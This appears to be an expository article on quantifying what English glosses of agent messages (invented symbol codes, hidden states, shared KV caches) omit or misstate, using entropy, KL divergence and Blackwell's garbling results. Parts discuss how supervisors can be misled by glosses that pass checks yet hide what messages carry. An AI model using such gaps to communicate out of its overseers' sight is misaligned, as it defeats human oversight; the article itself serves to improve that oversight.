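# Measuring information lost when agent messages are rendered in natural language

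## Agent messages, their English renderings, and the idea of lost information

Artificial agents that work together on a task usually have to communicate. Some send each other ordinary English sentences. Others send strings of invented symbols, lists of numbers or blocks of a neural network's internal state, which people cannot read directly. To learn what these agents exchange, people use a rendering, which is a phrase or a few sentences in English or another natural language that stand in for the original message. Linguists would call this a gloss.

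An English gloss of an agent's message can leave out something the receiving agent got from the message, and it can add something the message does not support. People who rely on glosses to supervise agents, or to find out how a learned system works, need to know how large each error is. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, provides a unit for measuring these errors, the bit, and a few quantities that are easy to compute by hand in simple cases.

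### Codes that agents invent

The oldest kind of unreadable message comes from agents that start with no language. In *Emergent Language*, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 publications on languages that artificial agents develop through interaction, and traced the field back to a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis formalised. The usual modern form of that game is the reference game. One agent, the speaker, sees a target, such as a photograph of a bird, and sends a message to a second agent, the listener, which must pick the target out of several photographs using only the message. Both agents receive a reward when the listener picks correctly, and over many rounds training strengthens the habits of sending and choosing that led to rewards. Nobody tells the agents what a symbol should mean. In a close variant, the reconstruction game, the listener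 must rebuild the target from the message instead of choosing among photographs.

Agents also develop codes in richer settings. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), agents that each had partial knowledge of a shared grid world learned from scratch to act and communicate while gathering valuable objects or carrying out actions in the right order. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studies a driving game in which two cars that cannot see each other must cross an intersection without colliding. The cars exchange vectors (ordered lists of numbers) and learn to cross safely, but a safe crossing does not reveal what information the vectors carry. The cars might report their exact coordinates at every step or announce only when they enter and leave the intersection. Both strategies work, but they need very different glosses.

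Language models that start out fluent in English can still drift away from it. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language-model agents a fictional emergency in which one agent sees the symptoms of an alien patient and can treat it, and the other has the list of remedies. With a limit of 2,000 characters per round, the agents kept to English. With a limit of 150, and a separate channel for discussing earlier rounds, agents running on three proprietary models invented codes to save characters, with no monitor to evade. In one run, "@L12gA" stood for an instruction to sound a gentle, sustained tone near all six faces of the patient at once for twelve seconds, starting from the left, then let the tone fade and wait for a hum to settle. An outsider might guess what the 12 means, but probably not the rest.

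The codes improved success rates, though unevenly. The run that produced "@L12gA" succeeded in a third of its rounds, and the best run, which used a different code for the same instruction, succeeded in 80 percent. Three runs that kept using clipped English succeeded in either 7 percent of their rounds or none. Most runs at the tight budget still failed, and the two open-weight models in the study never developed a code.

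### Latent messages

A latent message consists of a language model's internal numbers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a vector for every token, called the hidden state. Each layer also derives pairs of vectors, called keys and values, from the hidden states and stores them in the KV cache, or attention cache, so that later steps can use information from earlier tokens. This cache ordinarily stays inside one model. In latent communication, one agent sends its hidden states or the cache itself to another agent, which computes with them directly, without any text in between.

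Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a chain of four such agents: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. At each step, an agent feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input instead of choosing a word. After up to 80 of these steps, it passes its whole cache to the next agent, which places it in front of its own. Only the last agent writes text, so a person who wants to follow the work of the planner or the critic has nothing to read. The system reached up to 14.6 percent higher accuracy than single models and agents that communicate in text, and produced 70.8 to 83.7 percent fewer output tokens.

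Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless. Their theorem states that the next agent's outputs are the same whether it receives the cache or takes the earlier agent's outputs directly as input. The theorem applies only to transfer between agents, so it doesn't establish how well an English description would preserve the information.

The raw capacities of tokens and hidden states are a poor guide to how much information a gloss loses. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of eighteen latent methods up to July 2026, puts the most that one token can convey at 15 to 17 bits, because vocabulary size is limited, and the raw capacity of one hidden state above 40,000 bits. Zou and colleagues make a similar comparison by a different route and conclude that one latent step of a small model can be worth about 236 tokens of text. But a gloss has many tokens, and raw capacity is the number of patterns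 a vector could hold, most of which may have nothing to do with the task. Liu also warns that a larger payload need not contain more useful information. To measure a loss, one must first decide what the information is about.

Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) write in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* that agents in every deployed system of cooperating language models still exchange natural-language text.

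### State, message, gloss and context

Five letters are enough for the rest. The state, X, is what the speaker knows or observes when it sends the message. The message is M, whether it is a symbol string, a vector or a block of cache. The gloss is G, and the reader is the person or model that has only the gloss. The listener, which receives M itself, also has information of its own, its context C, and after the message arrives it takes an action, A. The parts are the same in a game with pictures and in an exchange between language models, as the bird game of Andreas and colleagues and a test by Deng and colleagues show side by side:

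| Letter | Meaning | Bird reference game | Passage with a missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | the speaker's state | the birds it sees and which one is the target | the full passage |
| M | the message | a learned vector | internal state from reading the passage |
| C | the listener's context | the pictures in front of it | the question, and the passage with the answer blanked out |
| A | the listener's action | its choice of picture | its answer |
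| G | a possible gloss | a phrase about size or colour | an English description of that internal state |

The context matters because a listener usually knows something before it receives a message. In the runs of Deng and colleagues that used the cache, the listener answered 18 percent of the questions correctly with the answer blanked out and no useful message, and 66.5 percent when it read the full passage. A fair measure of what a message contributes therefore has to exclude the answers the listener would have gotten right without it.

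Most of the arithmetic uses one small example. A speaker directs a listener to one of four places, north, east, south or west, and marks the trip as urgent or not urgent. The eight combinations are equally likely, and the speaker has a separate message for each. The English vocabulary used for glosses has a word for each place but none for urgency, so both messages about north get the same gloss, "Go north".

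Languages often lack words for distinctions that other languages make. Andreas and colleagues imagine one language that names each of three shapes, including a hexagon, and another that has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. No word in the second language picks out the hexagon alone. Their translator pairs messages with phrases that lead a listener to similar beliefs. It chooses among phrases that human players used often, so it cannot express a distinction that those players never made.

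### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

The four quantities below are standard, and Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, derives all of them in a few pages.

**Entropy** measures how uncertain something is before anyone learns anything about it. If the possible values have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p log₂ p. For the eight equally likely states it is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the state. Unequal probabilities lower the entropy. If the three shapes are equally likely, and one has few sides while two have many, the word "few" or "many" has an entropy of 0.92 bits, compared with 1 bit if the two words were equally likely.

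**Conditional entropy**, H(X|G), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after seeing G. A reader of "Go north" still has two equally likely states to choose between, so log₂ 2 = 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The other three glosses leave the same amount.

**Mutual information** is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, so I(X;G) = H(X) − H(X|G) = 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The message itself leaves no uncertainty about the state, so I(X;M) = 3 − 0 = 3 bits.

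**Kullback–Leibler divergence**, also called relative entropy, measures how far a belief is from the truth. If the true probabilities are p and someone believes q, the divergence is Σ p log₂(p/q). Suppose a reader sees "Go north", reasons that an urgent trip would probably have been described as urgent, and puts the chance of urgency at one in four when the true chance is one half. The divergence is then ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¾) = 0.50 − 0.29 = 0.21 bits.

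Witten explains the number through repeated observation. After N messages, the probability that the mistaken belief assigns to what actually happened shrinks roughly as 2 to the power −0.21N, so the error becomes clear after fewer messages when the divergence is larger. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping truth and belief in the same example gives 0.19. The divergence is infinite when a reader assigns zero probability to something that does occur.

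Mutual information is itself a divergence, between the actual joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if they were independent. In the example, each state occurs with its proper gloss with probability 1/8. If states and glosses were independent, each such pair would occur with probability 1/32. The ratio is 4 for every pair, so the mutual information is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, as before.

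### Why a gloss cannot carry more than its message

A person writing a gloss G may have only the message M to look at. Under Witten's monotonicity rule, two observations together reveal at least as much about X as either one alone, so I(X; M and G) is at least I(X;G). But G tells a person who already has M nothing further about the state, because M was the only input to G connected to the state. M and G together therefore provide exactly I(X;M), so I(X;G) cannot exceed I(X;M). This remains true if the writer uses a dictionary or chooses randomly between synonyms. A richer vocabulary could raise the gloss in the example from 2 bits to 3, but no higher.

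The condition about looking only at the message matters because a writer who sees anything else may add information that the message lacked. For example, the gloss "Go north, quickly" may do so if the writer also watches the game and notices an alarm light. General background knowledge doesn't cause this problem. The instruction behind "@L12gA" ends with waiting for the hum to settle, and the six characters don't need to spell that out because the ending is part of one of the scenario's fourteen fixed procedure templates. A writer who knows the templates can supply the ending by decoding the message. But if the writer has also seen this particular patient's symptoms, they are a second source of information, and comparing G with M no longer measures the quality of the rendering.

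The same rule applies to a converter between models. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), a learned transformation converts the speaker's cache into one that a different model can use, and the listener acts on the converted cache and its own input. The conversion can lose information about what the speaker read but cannot add any, so anyone measuring the loss should specify whether M is the original cache or the converted one.

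Context also complicates the comparison. Suppose the speaker sends only the number of steps clockwise from the last destination to the new one. If the last destination was equally likely to be any of the four, "two steps" gives an outsider 0 bits about the new destination, but it gives 2 bits to the listener, which remembers the last one. The inequality still holds for any fixed context C if both sides are computed for someone who knows C. But even if a word-for-word gloss of this message lost no information, a reader without the context would learn nothing from it about the new destination.

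All of this assumes an ideal recipient who knows exactly how often each message occurs with each state. A human supervisor gets no information from the raw vector and 2 bits from "Go north", so the gloss is more useful to them even though it contains less information.

### Precision and completeness

A gloss is precise to the extent that the message supports what the gloss asserts, and complete to the extent that it keeps the message's information about the state. "Go north" is fully precise because it is true whenever it appears, and two-thirds complete because it keeps two of the message's three bits.

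Glosses can have either property without the other. "Go somewhere", as the gloss of every message, is always true but carries no information. "Go north at once", as the gloss of both messages about north, keeps the same 2 bits as "Go north" but is wrong about urgency half the time. A faulty translator might also name the place correctly but always swap "urgent" and "not urgent". Its glosses would all be false, yet they would keep all 3 bits because they distinguish all eight states. Mutual information depends on which distinctions the glosses preserve, not on whether their words are accurate. A reader who knew about the swap could undo it and lose nothing, but one who took the words at face value would always be wrong about urgency.

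So a good completeness score is not evidence that a gloss is true, and checking a gloss for false statements will not reveal what it omits. Suppose the vectors in the driving game contain exact coordinates, and one is glossed as "I am entering the intersection". Someone who compares that sentence with the car's movements will find it correct at every crossing, and will have no reason to suspect that the vector also gives the other car exact coordinates.

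## Omission and misstatement measured in bits

A reader cannot recover a message from an incomplete gloss, so one way to measure the loss is H(M|G), the uncertainty about the message that remains once the gloss is known. In the example with four places and two levels of urgency, "Go north" could stand for two equally likely messages, so H(M|G) is 1 bit. This equals the information the gloss omits because the speaker has exactly one message for each state. Most codes don't have this property, so the two quantities can differ.

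### Why uncertainty about the message overcounts

Suppose the speaker has two interchangeable messages for each of the eight states and picks between them by tossing a coin. A reader of "Go north" now faces four possible messages, so H(M|G) rises to 2 bits, but the only thing the speaker knew that the reader doesn't is whether the trip is urgent. Noise also inflates H(M|G). If the channel appends a random symbol with four equally likely values to every message, H(M|G) rises by another 2 bits, none of which a translator should render.

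The identity H(M|G) = I(X;M|G) + H(M|X,G) separates the two parts. The first term is the information about the state that the message has and the gloss lacks. The second is the uncertainty about the message that remains for someone who knows both the state and the gloss, due to synonyms, noise and any other variation unrelated to X. In the coin toss example without noise, each term is 1 bit.

Synonyms are common in the codes that agents invent. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) broke such codes into meaningful pieces and found more synonymy than ambiguity. This makes sense because training penalises ambiguity but not redundancy. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) points out that a speaker can choose from several symbols for each input and still be informative, as long as the sets for different inputs barely overlap.

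English also allows many wordings of the same meaning, and Sivan and Tsodyks (2024), in *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication*, tried to measure how much information the choice of wording carries. They used a language model to estimate how surprising each clause was, given the preceding text, in twenty spoken stories collected by the linguist William Labov. The estimate was about 40 bits per clause. When they showed the model a paraphrase of the story first, about 20 bits per clause remained, which they attribute to wording.

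If the original story is the message M and the paraphrase is the gloss G, the second measurement estimates H(M|G). By this measure, a gloss written to preserve the meaning of every clause would still appear to lose half of the text's information. The estimate is rough. Some clauses came out with negative bits of meaning, and any meaning the paraphrase dropped would make the share due to wording look too large.

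One remedy is to group synonymous messages and compute the entropy over the groups. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) calls this semantic entropy and shows that it never exceeds ordinary entropy. But grouping requires knowing which messages mean the same thing, and the translator of an unreadable code is still trying to find that out.

### Messages made of continuous numbers

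Hidden states and caches pose a different problem because their values vary almost continuously. A continuous variable has infinite entropy in the ordinary sense, so the usual substitute is differential entropy, which applies the same formula to a probability density. Its value depends on the units used.

Suppose the speaker sends a single number, picked at random between 0 and 0.25 for an ordinary trip north and between 0.25 and 0.5 for an urgent one. To a reader of "Go north", the number could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so its differential entropy is log₂ 0.5 = −1 bit. If every message is multiplied by 4, which the listener can undo by dividing, the interval has width 2 and the differential entropy becomes +1 bit. In general, *NMINE* (2026) shows that multiplying by a adds log a to the differential entropy.

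The difference between two differential entropies does not have this problem. Someone who knows the urgency as well as the gloss can halve the interval, which lowers the entropy by 1 bit both before and after the multiplication. That difference is I(X;M|G). *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) accordingly rejects differential entropy by itself as a measure of information but accepts differences that equal mutual information.

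Mutual information can still fail if the state is also continuous. When a network computes its vector deterministically from a continuous input, the mutual information between the two is infinite, according to *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018). With a finite set of inputs, mutual information can instead be constant, as described in *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026). For example, if X is the identity of one of 1,024 equally likely photographs, and the network gives each photograph a different vector, I(X;M) is 10 bits regardless of what the network has learned. Both results are reasons to define X as a short list of distinctions, such as place and urgency, that many inputs share.

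### Omission loss

The omission loss is the information about the state that the message has and the gloss lacks:

I(X;M|G) = H(X|G) − H(X|M) = I(X;M) − I(X;G)

By definition, the first expression equals H(X|G) − H(X|M,G), and H(X|M,G) equals H(X|M) if the translator worked only from the message. For "Go north" the result is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Synonyms, channel noise and a change of units do not affect this result or the completeness of 2/3.

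Subtracting H(X|M) means that information the speaker left out of the message doesn't count as a loss in the gloss. If the speaker used one message for both kinds of trip north, a reader of "Go north" would still be 1 bit short of the full state, but so would the listener, so the omission loss would be zero.

### How a reader's false beliefs add to the loss

An omission loss of 1 bit is the loss for an ideal reader, but real readers may have wrong beliefs. Let p(x|g) be the actual probability of state x given gloss g, and q(x|g) the probability that the reader assigns to it. Log loss, a standard penalty for such predictions, is −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the reader gave to the state that turned out to be true.

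The reader's loss splits in two because −log₂ q is the sum of −log₂ p and log₂(p/q). On average, the first part is H(X|G). The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the reader's belief from the truth, averaged over glosses. Someone who fully understands the message pays H(X|M) on average. Subtracting that leaves the reader's extra loss:

extra loss = I(X;M|G) + average of D( p(x|g) ‖ q(x|g) )

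The first term is the omission loss and the second is the misstatement loss. Neither can be negative.

A reader of "Go north" might assume with probability 0.9 that the trip is not urgent, when half of the trips are urgent. That reader loses 0.15 bits on each non-urgent trip and 3.32 bits on each urgent one, an average of 1.74 bits. Omission accounts for 1 bit of this average and misstatement for the other 0.74. If the reader were 99 percent sure, the average loss would be 3.33 bits, more than the 3 bits lost by a reader who had no gloss and spread their belief evenly over the eight states.

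*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves the same kind of split for classifiers, which compress the features of a case into a predicted probability. The features correspond to the message, and the predicted probability to the reader's belief. The result holds for every proper loss, meaning any penalty that a forecaster minimises by reporting honest probabilities. With squared error on the probability of "not urgent", for instance, the omission adds 0.25 to the loss of the reader who is 90 percent sure, and the false belief adds 0.16. Squared error cannot exceed 1, while log loss has no upper limit, so log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily.

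The two losses have different remedies. If someone tells the reader that half of all trips are urgent, the misstatement loss disappears, but the omission loss stays at 1 bit, and only a richer gloss can reduce it. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado make a similar point about recalibration, which adjusts a classifier's probabilities to match observed frequencies. They note that it can correct misplaced confidence but cannot restore information lost in compression.

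Checking whether a reader's probabilities match the observed frequencies therefore won't detect an omission. In an example by Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, an event has a 90 percent chance in half of all cases and a 10 percent chance in the rest, and a predictor always answers 50 percent. The event occurs half of the time, so the predictor passes the check, but it loses 0.53 bits per case. *Beyond calibration* (2022) describes the undetected part as the variation of the true probabilities around their average. Among trips with the gloss "Go north", the chance of urgency given the message is either 0 or 1, and the check measures only the average, one half.

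The boundary between omission and misstatement depends on whether one starts from the gloss or from the reader's belief. Suppose a gloss gives both place and urgency, but the reader doesn't know the word "urgent" and treats both kinds of trip as equally likely. The 1-bit loss is entirely misstatement if one starts from the gloss, even though the gloss omits nothing and contains nothing false. The same bit counts as lost information if one starts from the reader's belief, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado do with a classifier's score. The definition used here starts from the gloss, so the misstatement loss includes failures to use what the gloss contains.

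### Detail that the translator invents

Translators also add things. H(G|M), the uncertainty about the gloss for someone who has the message, is not a reliable way to detect additions, for the same reason that H(M|G) fails, even though a gloss full of random additions is hard to predict.

The table gives the losses for several ways of glossing the two messages about north, assuming that the translator treats the other places in the same way. The losses are for a literal reader who trusts the stated place, gives probability 0.9 to whatever the wording implies about urgency, and draws no conclusion about urgency when the wording doesn't mention it.

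| Gloss | H(M\|G) | H(G\|M) | Omission loss | Misstatement loss, literal reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Go north" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Go north" or "Head north", at random | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always "Go north at once" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.74 |
| "Go north at once" or "Go north, no hurry", at random | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Urgency correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Urgency always swapped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.32 |

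Random additions about urgency raise H(G|M) by 1 bit, but so does a harmless random choice between "go" and "head". A translator who adds "at once" to every gloss is also inventing content, but H(G|M) stays at zero because the addition is predictable.

A calibrated reader, whose beliefs match the actual frequencies, has no misstatement loss in any row, even with the swapped glosses. Misstatement loss therefore depends on both the gloss and the reader, and a figure for it means little unless the reader is specified.

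### Entropy scores for invented languages

Researchers who study invented codes use closely related quantities to compare messages with the features F of what the speaker saw. H(M|F) is the uncertainty about the message given the features, and synonyms raise it. H(F|M) is the uncertainty about the features given the message, and ambiguity raises it. Linguists used both before the recent work on neural agents. *Optimization models of natural communication* (2014) treats H(M|F) as the speaker's effort and H(F|M) as the hearer's.

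Ohmer, Duda and Bruni (2022), in *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication*, turn the two entropies into scores between 0 and 1:

consistency = 1 − H(M|F)/H(M)

effectiveness = 1 − H(F|M)/H(F)

Normalised mutual information combines the other two scores by taking their harmonic mean, which equals I(F;M) divided by the average of H(F) and H(M). For all three, a higher value means a closer match, although the survey by Peters and colleagues at one point describes low consistency values as better.

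If F is the chosen state, effectiveness is the share of the state's entropy that the message resolves. A gloss can be scored the same way, and completeness is the gloss's effectiveness divided by the message's. In the example, completeness is 2/3 divided by 1, or 2/3.

### What a combined score conceals

Two codes for the eight states can have the same normalised mutual information but lose very different amounts of information. In one, the speaker has two interchangeable messages for every state, so nothing is lost. In the other, the speaker has one message for each place except north, which has separate messages for urgent and ordinary trips. This code drops urgency for three of the four places, an average loss of 0.75 bits. Both codes score 0.86 because the measure penalises synonyms and missing distinctions equally.

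Ohmer, Duda and Bruni trained a speaker agent that saw an object and a list of which of its attributes mattered, so it might have to convey "red circle" in one round and just "circle" in another. The combined score was between 0.902 and 0.945 across their data sets. The shortfall from 1 was largely due to synonymy, so it doesn't mean the messages lost 5 to 10 percent of the information. The agents had several messages for the same concept, mostly for the more abstract concepts, but hardly ever one message for several concepts. Effectiveness rose and fell with the agents' accuracy across data sets, while low consistency did little harm.

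*Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (2023) tested algorithms that find clusters in networks and found that the choice of measure also substantially affected which algorithm looked best. It attributes part of the bias to dividing by an average of both entropies, and recommends a measure normalised on one side only. Completeness is also normalised on one side only, by I(X;M), so adding synonyms to the code doesn't change it.

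Reporting the loss for each distinction separately is more informative than reporting any total. Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, had agents refer to 64 kinds of object that varied in colour, size and shape, with four values of each. Before the game, they trained some agents' vision to emphasise one attribute. Effectiveness averaged 0.868 for the attributes that an agent favoured and 0.468 for the others. Since each attribute has four equally likely values, or 2 bits of entropy, the messages conveyed about 1.7 bits about a favoured attribute and 0.9 bits about each of the others. The rewards hardly reflected this difference, averaging between 0.914 and 0.968 across all groups of agents, because the listener only had to tell the target from two other objects. Guessing would earn 0.33.

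The losses measured for separate distinctions do not always add up to the total loss. Suppose a message gives the answers to two independent yes-or-no distinctions, and the gloss shows only whether the answers match. The gloss leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about each answer, which suggests a loss of 2 bits, but it keeps 1 of the message's 2 bits, so the total loss is 1 bit. The sum can also be too low. If the message itself shows only whether the answers match, and the gloss shows nothing about them, each separate loss is zero but the joint loss is 1 bit. Measuring the loss for the first distinction, then the loss for the second given the first, produces figures that add up to the total.

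These entropies also treat each complete message as a unit, so two long messages that differ in one symbol count as simply different. Peters and colleagues note this limitation for more complex languages. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) instead works at the level of characters and positions, with separate measures for synonymy, ambiguity and how freely word order varies.

### The loss depends on what counts as the state

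Every figure so far assumes that X includes both place and urgency. With that choice, the gloss "Go north" has a completeness of two-thirds. If nobody had thought of urgency, X would be place alone. The message has 2 bits about place and the gloss keeps both bits, so completeness would be 100 percent, with no omission loss. If X were urgency alone, the same gloss would have a completeness of zero.

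Adding a distinction to the list can never lower the omission loss in bits, by the same monotonicity rule that ruled out a gloss more informative than its message. Completeness is a ratio, so it falls when the gloss drops the new distinction and rises when the gloss keeps it. A translator could therefore improve the score by listing more distinctions that the gloss already keeps.

H(M|G) is useful despite its overcounting because, for messages made of discrete symbols, the omission loss cannot exceed it, whatever X is. If H(M|G) is close to zero, the gloss nearly determines the message, so it cannot be missing any sizeable distinction, even one that nobody listed. If H(M|G) is large and the omission loss is small, the remainder may be synonyms and noise, or it may be something that nobody listed, and we cannot tell which from these two numbers alone.

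Mu and Goodman's experiments in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021) left an ambiguous remainder of this kind. Two agents looked at the same pictures of coloured shapes, and the speaker had to identify the target picture for the listener. The listener classified 97 to 98 percent of the pictures correctly, where chance is 50 percent. Yet the messages matched the targets' colour and shape at only 0.04, on a scale where 0 is a chance-level match and 1 a perfect one. Knowing the colour and shape still left 7.3 bits of uncertainty about the message, more than the 4.9 bits it takes to name one of the 30 combinations.

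The messages worked, but colour and shape explained very little about them. The speaker might have had very many synonyms for "red triangle", or it might have been describing something else in the picture. Mu and Goodman favour the second explanation because agents from this game did poorly when they had to refer to whole sets of different pictures, which suggests that their messages relied on incidental patterns in single images. This evidence is indirect, but if Mu and Goodman are right, a dictionary that defined these messages by colour and shape could have a small omission loss for those two features and still miss most of what the listener used.

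The design of a game can make a list more trustworthy. When Mu and Goodman showed the two agents different pictures of the same concept, incidental details of one picture no longer helped the listener. The match with the listed concepts rose to 0.66 and the remaining uncertainty fell to 2.4 bits, but accuracy dropped to 88 percent on familiar concepts and 75 percent on new ones. In the experiment with 64 kinds of object, the agents also saw different images of the target, with walls and floors of varying colour. A message about the wall would not have helped the listener, so it was reasonable to leave the wall off the list.

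Outside such games, nobody controls what a message might be useful for. In the missing-answer test by Deng and colleagues, a gloss that gave only the answer would have no omission loss if X is the answer, but could have a large loss if X is the whole passage.

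## Beliefs, decisions and rare distinctions

The omission and misstatement losses are averages over everything a speaker sends. A translator choosing an English phrase for one message needs a score for that pairing, and anyone who acts on the phrase needs to know how much reward they could lose if the score is poor. Andreas and colleagues provide both. They treat a message and a phrase as having the same meaning if both lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's state, and they prove a limit on the reward that agents lose when the two beliefs differ.

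### Scoring a phrase by the belief it produces

Let β(m,c) be the probabilities that a listener with context c assigns to the speaker's possible states after receiving message m, and β(g,c) the probabilities it would assign after hearing phrase g. The distance from the message to the phrase is

q(m,g) = Σ p(x,c|m,g) · D( β(m,c) ‖ β(g,c) )

Here q is a distance, though earlier it stood for a reader's belief. The factor D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the belief β(m,c) that the message induces treated as the true distribution. Bayes' rule gives β(m,c) from how often the agent sends m in each state. To estimate β(g,c), Andreas and colleagues trained a model on records of people describing the same kinds of things or playing the same game, so a phrase means whatever those people used it to mean.

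The sum runs over every combination of state x and context c, weighted by p(x,c|m,g). The weight is proportional to p(x,c) · p(m|x) · p(g|x), which is how often the combination arises, times the chance that the agent would send m in state x, times the chance that a person would say g in that state. The average therefore covers only situations in which the agent might send m and a person might say g.

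In the game with four places and two levels of urgency, the listener has no context, so the divergence is the same in every term of the sum. The message identifies one state. If people say "Go north" equally often for urgent and ordinary trips, the phrase leaves two equally likely states, and the distance is 1 bit. The proof below needs natural logarithms, which give 0.69 nats. Without context, the average of q over all messages equals the omission loss plus the misstatement loss of a reader who understands phrases as people normally use them.

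The translator picks the phrase with the smallest q, and that smallest value measures what the vocabulary cannot express. If the vocabulary has no word for urgency, no phrase comes closer than 0.69 nats to the message about an urgent trip north. If the vocabulary does include "urgent" and the translator still writes "Go north", the smallest possible distance is 0 and the whole 0.69 is due to a poor choice of phrase. Reporting both the smallest distance and the distance of the chosen phrase separates a limited vocabulary from a bad translation. The smallest distance also depends on the translator's list of phrases. For a game about colours, Andreas and colleagues used single words that appeared at least five times in their data, and a translator that could combine words might get closer.

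A simpler rule would pick whatever people most often say in situations where the agent sends m. It differs from the belief rule when people use several strategies. In the driving game, some players might report absolute positions and others relative ones. If the agent reports relative positions but most people don't, the simpler rule favours a common phrase about absolute position. The belief rule picks the rarer matching phrase, as long as the phrases from other strategies have a distance above 0.

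### What a difference in belief can cost

Proposition 1 of Andreas and colleagues concerns a game in which the speaker sends one message and the listener takes one action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the two agents' observations and the action. The listener chooses the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. If every phrase is within D nats of its message, the average reward of a listener who hears the phrases is at most √(2D) lower than that of one who understands the messages.

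The proof has three steps:

1. Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into total variation distance, δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs assign to the same event. The divergence is at least 2δ².
2. The distance q averages over contexts, and by Jensen's inequality an average of squares is at least the square of the average. So the average δ is at most √(D/2).
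3. Switching between two beliefs that are δ apart changes the expected reward of any one action by at most δ. The action that the listener would have chosen after the message therefore loses at most δ when the phrase's belief replaces the message's. Under the phrase's belief, the listener's actual choice is at least as good. Going back to the message's belief, which is the correct one, costs that choice at most another δ. The total is at most 2δ, or on average √(2D).

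For "Go north", D is 0.69 nats, so the guarantee limits the listener's loss to √(2D), or 1.18. This adds nothing, because no listener can lose more than 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A listener who gets a reward of 1 only if both the place and the urgency are right, and has to guess the urgency, loses 0.5 on average. The guarantee is useful only when D is below 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits. To limit the loss to 0.1, every phrase would have to be within 0.005 nats of its message, or less than a hundredth of a bit. If a listener can lose up to 1,000 instead of 1, the limit is also 1,000 times larger.

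The proof also changes how it weights contexts partway through, which can make the result false. In q, a context's weight depends on how often the agent would send m and a person would say g. In the reward calculation, it depends only on how often the context occurs. For example, a speaker might send only the number of steps clockwise from the last destination, which the listener remembers. If "two steps" is translated as "Go south", q counts only contexts where the agent would send the first and a person would say the second. The last destination was north in all of these, so both expressions give the listener the same correct belief. The distance q is therefore 0, and by Proposition 1 the translation should lose no reward. But a translator who always renders "two steps" as "Go south" sends the listener to the wrong place whenever the last destination was not north, which is three times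 out of four. The accurate translation, "Go to the opposite place", also has a distance of 0, so q ranks the two translations equally.

A simple fix is to weight each context by how often it occurs with the message, regardless of what a person would have said. The distance of "Go south" then becomes infinite, because the phrase gives the true state zero probability in three of the four contexts. All three steps of the proof also hold with these weights.

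Andreas and colleagues present the proposition as a result about idealised games, meant to give intuition. They tested the method separately on real tasks, where phrases chosen by belief distance conveyed the speaker's state better than phrases chosen by frequency.

### When matching beliefs and matching actions disagree

Even with the repair, the guarantee is only that similar beliefs lead to similar rewards. Listeners with very different beliefs can still earn similar rewards. Andreas and colleagues show this by translating "hexagon" into the language that has only "few" and "many" for the three shapes. In their game, the speaker tells the listener which shape it has, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The hexagon and the shape with few sides are large, but the other shape with many sides is small.

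If the shapes are equally likely, "many" leaves a one-in-two chance of a hexagon, a distance of 0.69 nats. The distance of "few" is infinite because a hexagon does not have few sides. But only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the correct lever. A translator judged by the listener's actions would therefore choose "few", which is false, while one judged by the listener's beliefs would choose "many", which is true but sometimes leads to the wrong lever.

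Andreas and colleagues chose beliefs because they wanted people to both understand learned systems and work with them. The same reasoning applies to a supervisor, who could test the gloss "few" by watching the lever, find it successful every time, and still misunderstand what the speaker had said.

### Comparing sources for every possible decision

A person might use a gloss for many decisions besides the one the agents face. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) studied when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision, whatever the possible actions and penalties for mistakes. It related this to garbling, where one source is a garbling of another if a person who sees only the second could produce the first from it, perhaps using random choices.

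Blackwell proved that a garbling is never more useful than the original. At first he proved the converse, that a source which is never more useful than another must be a garbling of it, only for cases with two possible states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credited Sherman and Stein with proving the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof and removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

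A gloss made only from the message is a garbling of it. An ideal listener who has the message could write the gloss and then do whatever a reader of the gloss would do, so an ideal decision-maker can never do better with the gloss than with the message, whatever is at stake. This is stronger than the rule that I(X;G) cannot exceed I(X;M), which compares only amounts of information. Conversely, if a gloss has any omission loss, nobody could regenerate the message's information about the state from it, so there is some decision in which its reader does worse than a reader of the message.

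People may test a different decision. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online economics lecture, includes a signal about a state with two values, say yes and no. The signal has three forms, which appear 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time when the answer is yes, and 10, 30 and 60 percent of the time when it is no. The middle form is equally likely either way, so it gives no evidence about the answer. A garbling replaces it with one of the other two forms, chosen by a coin toss.

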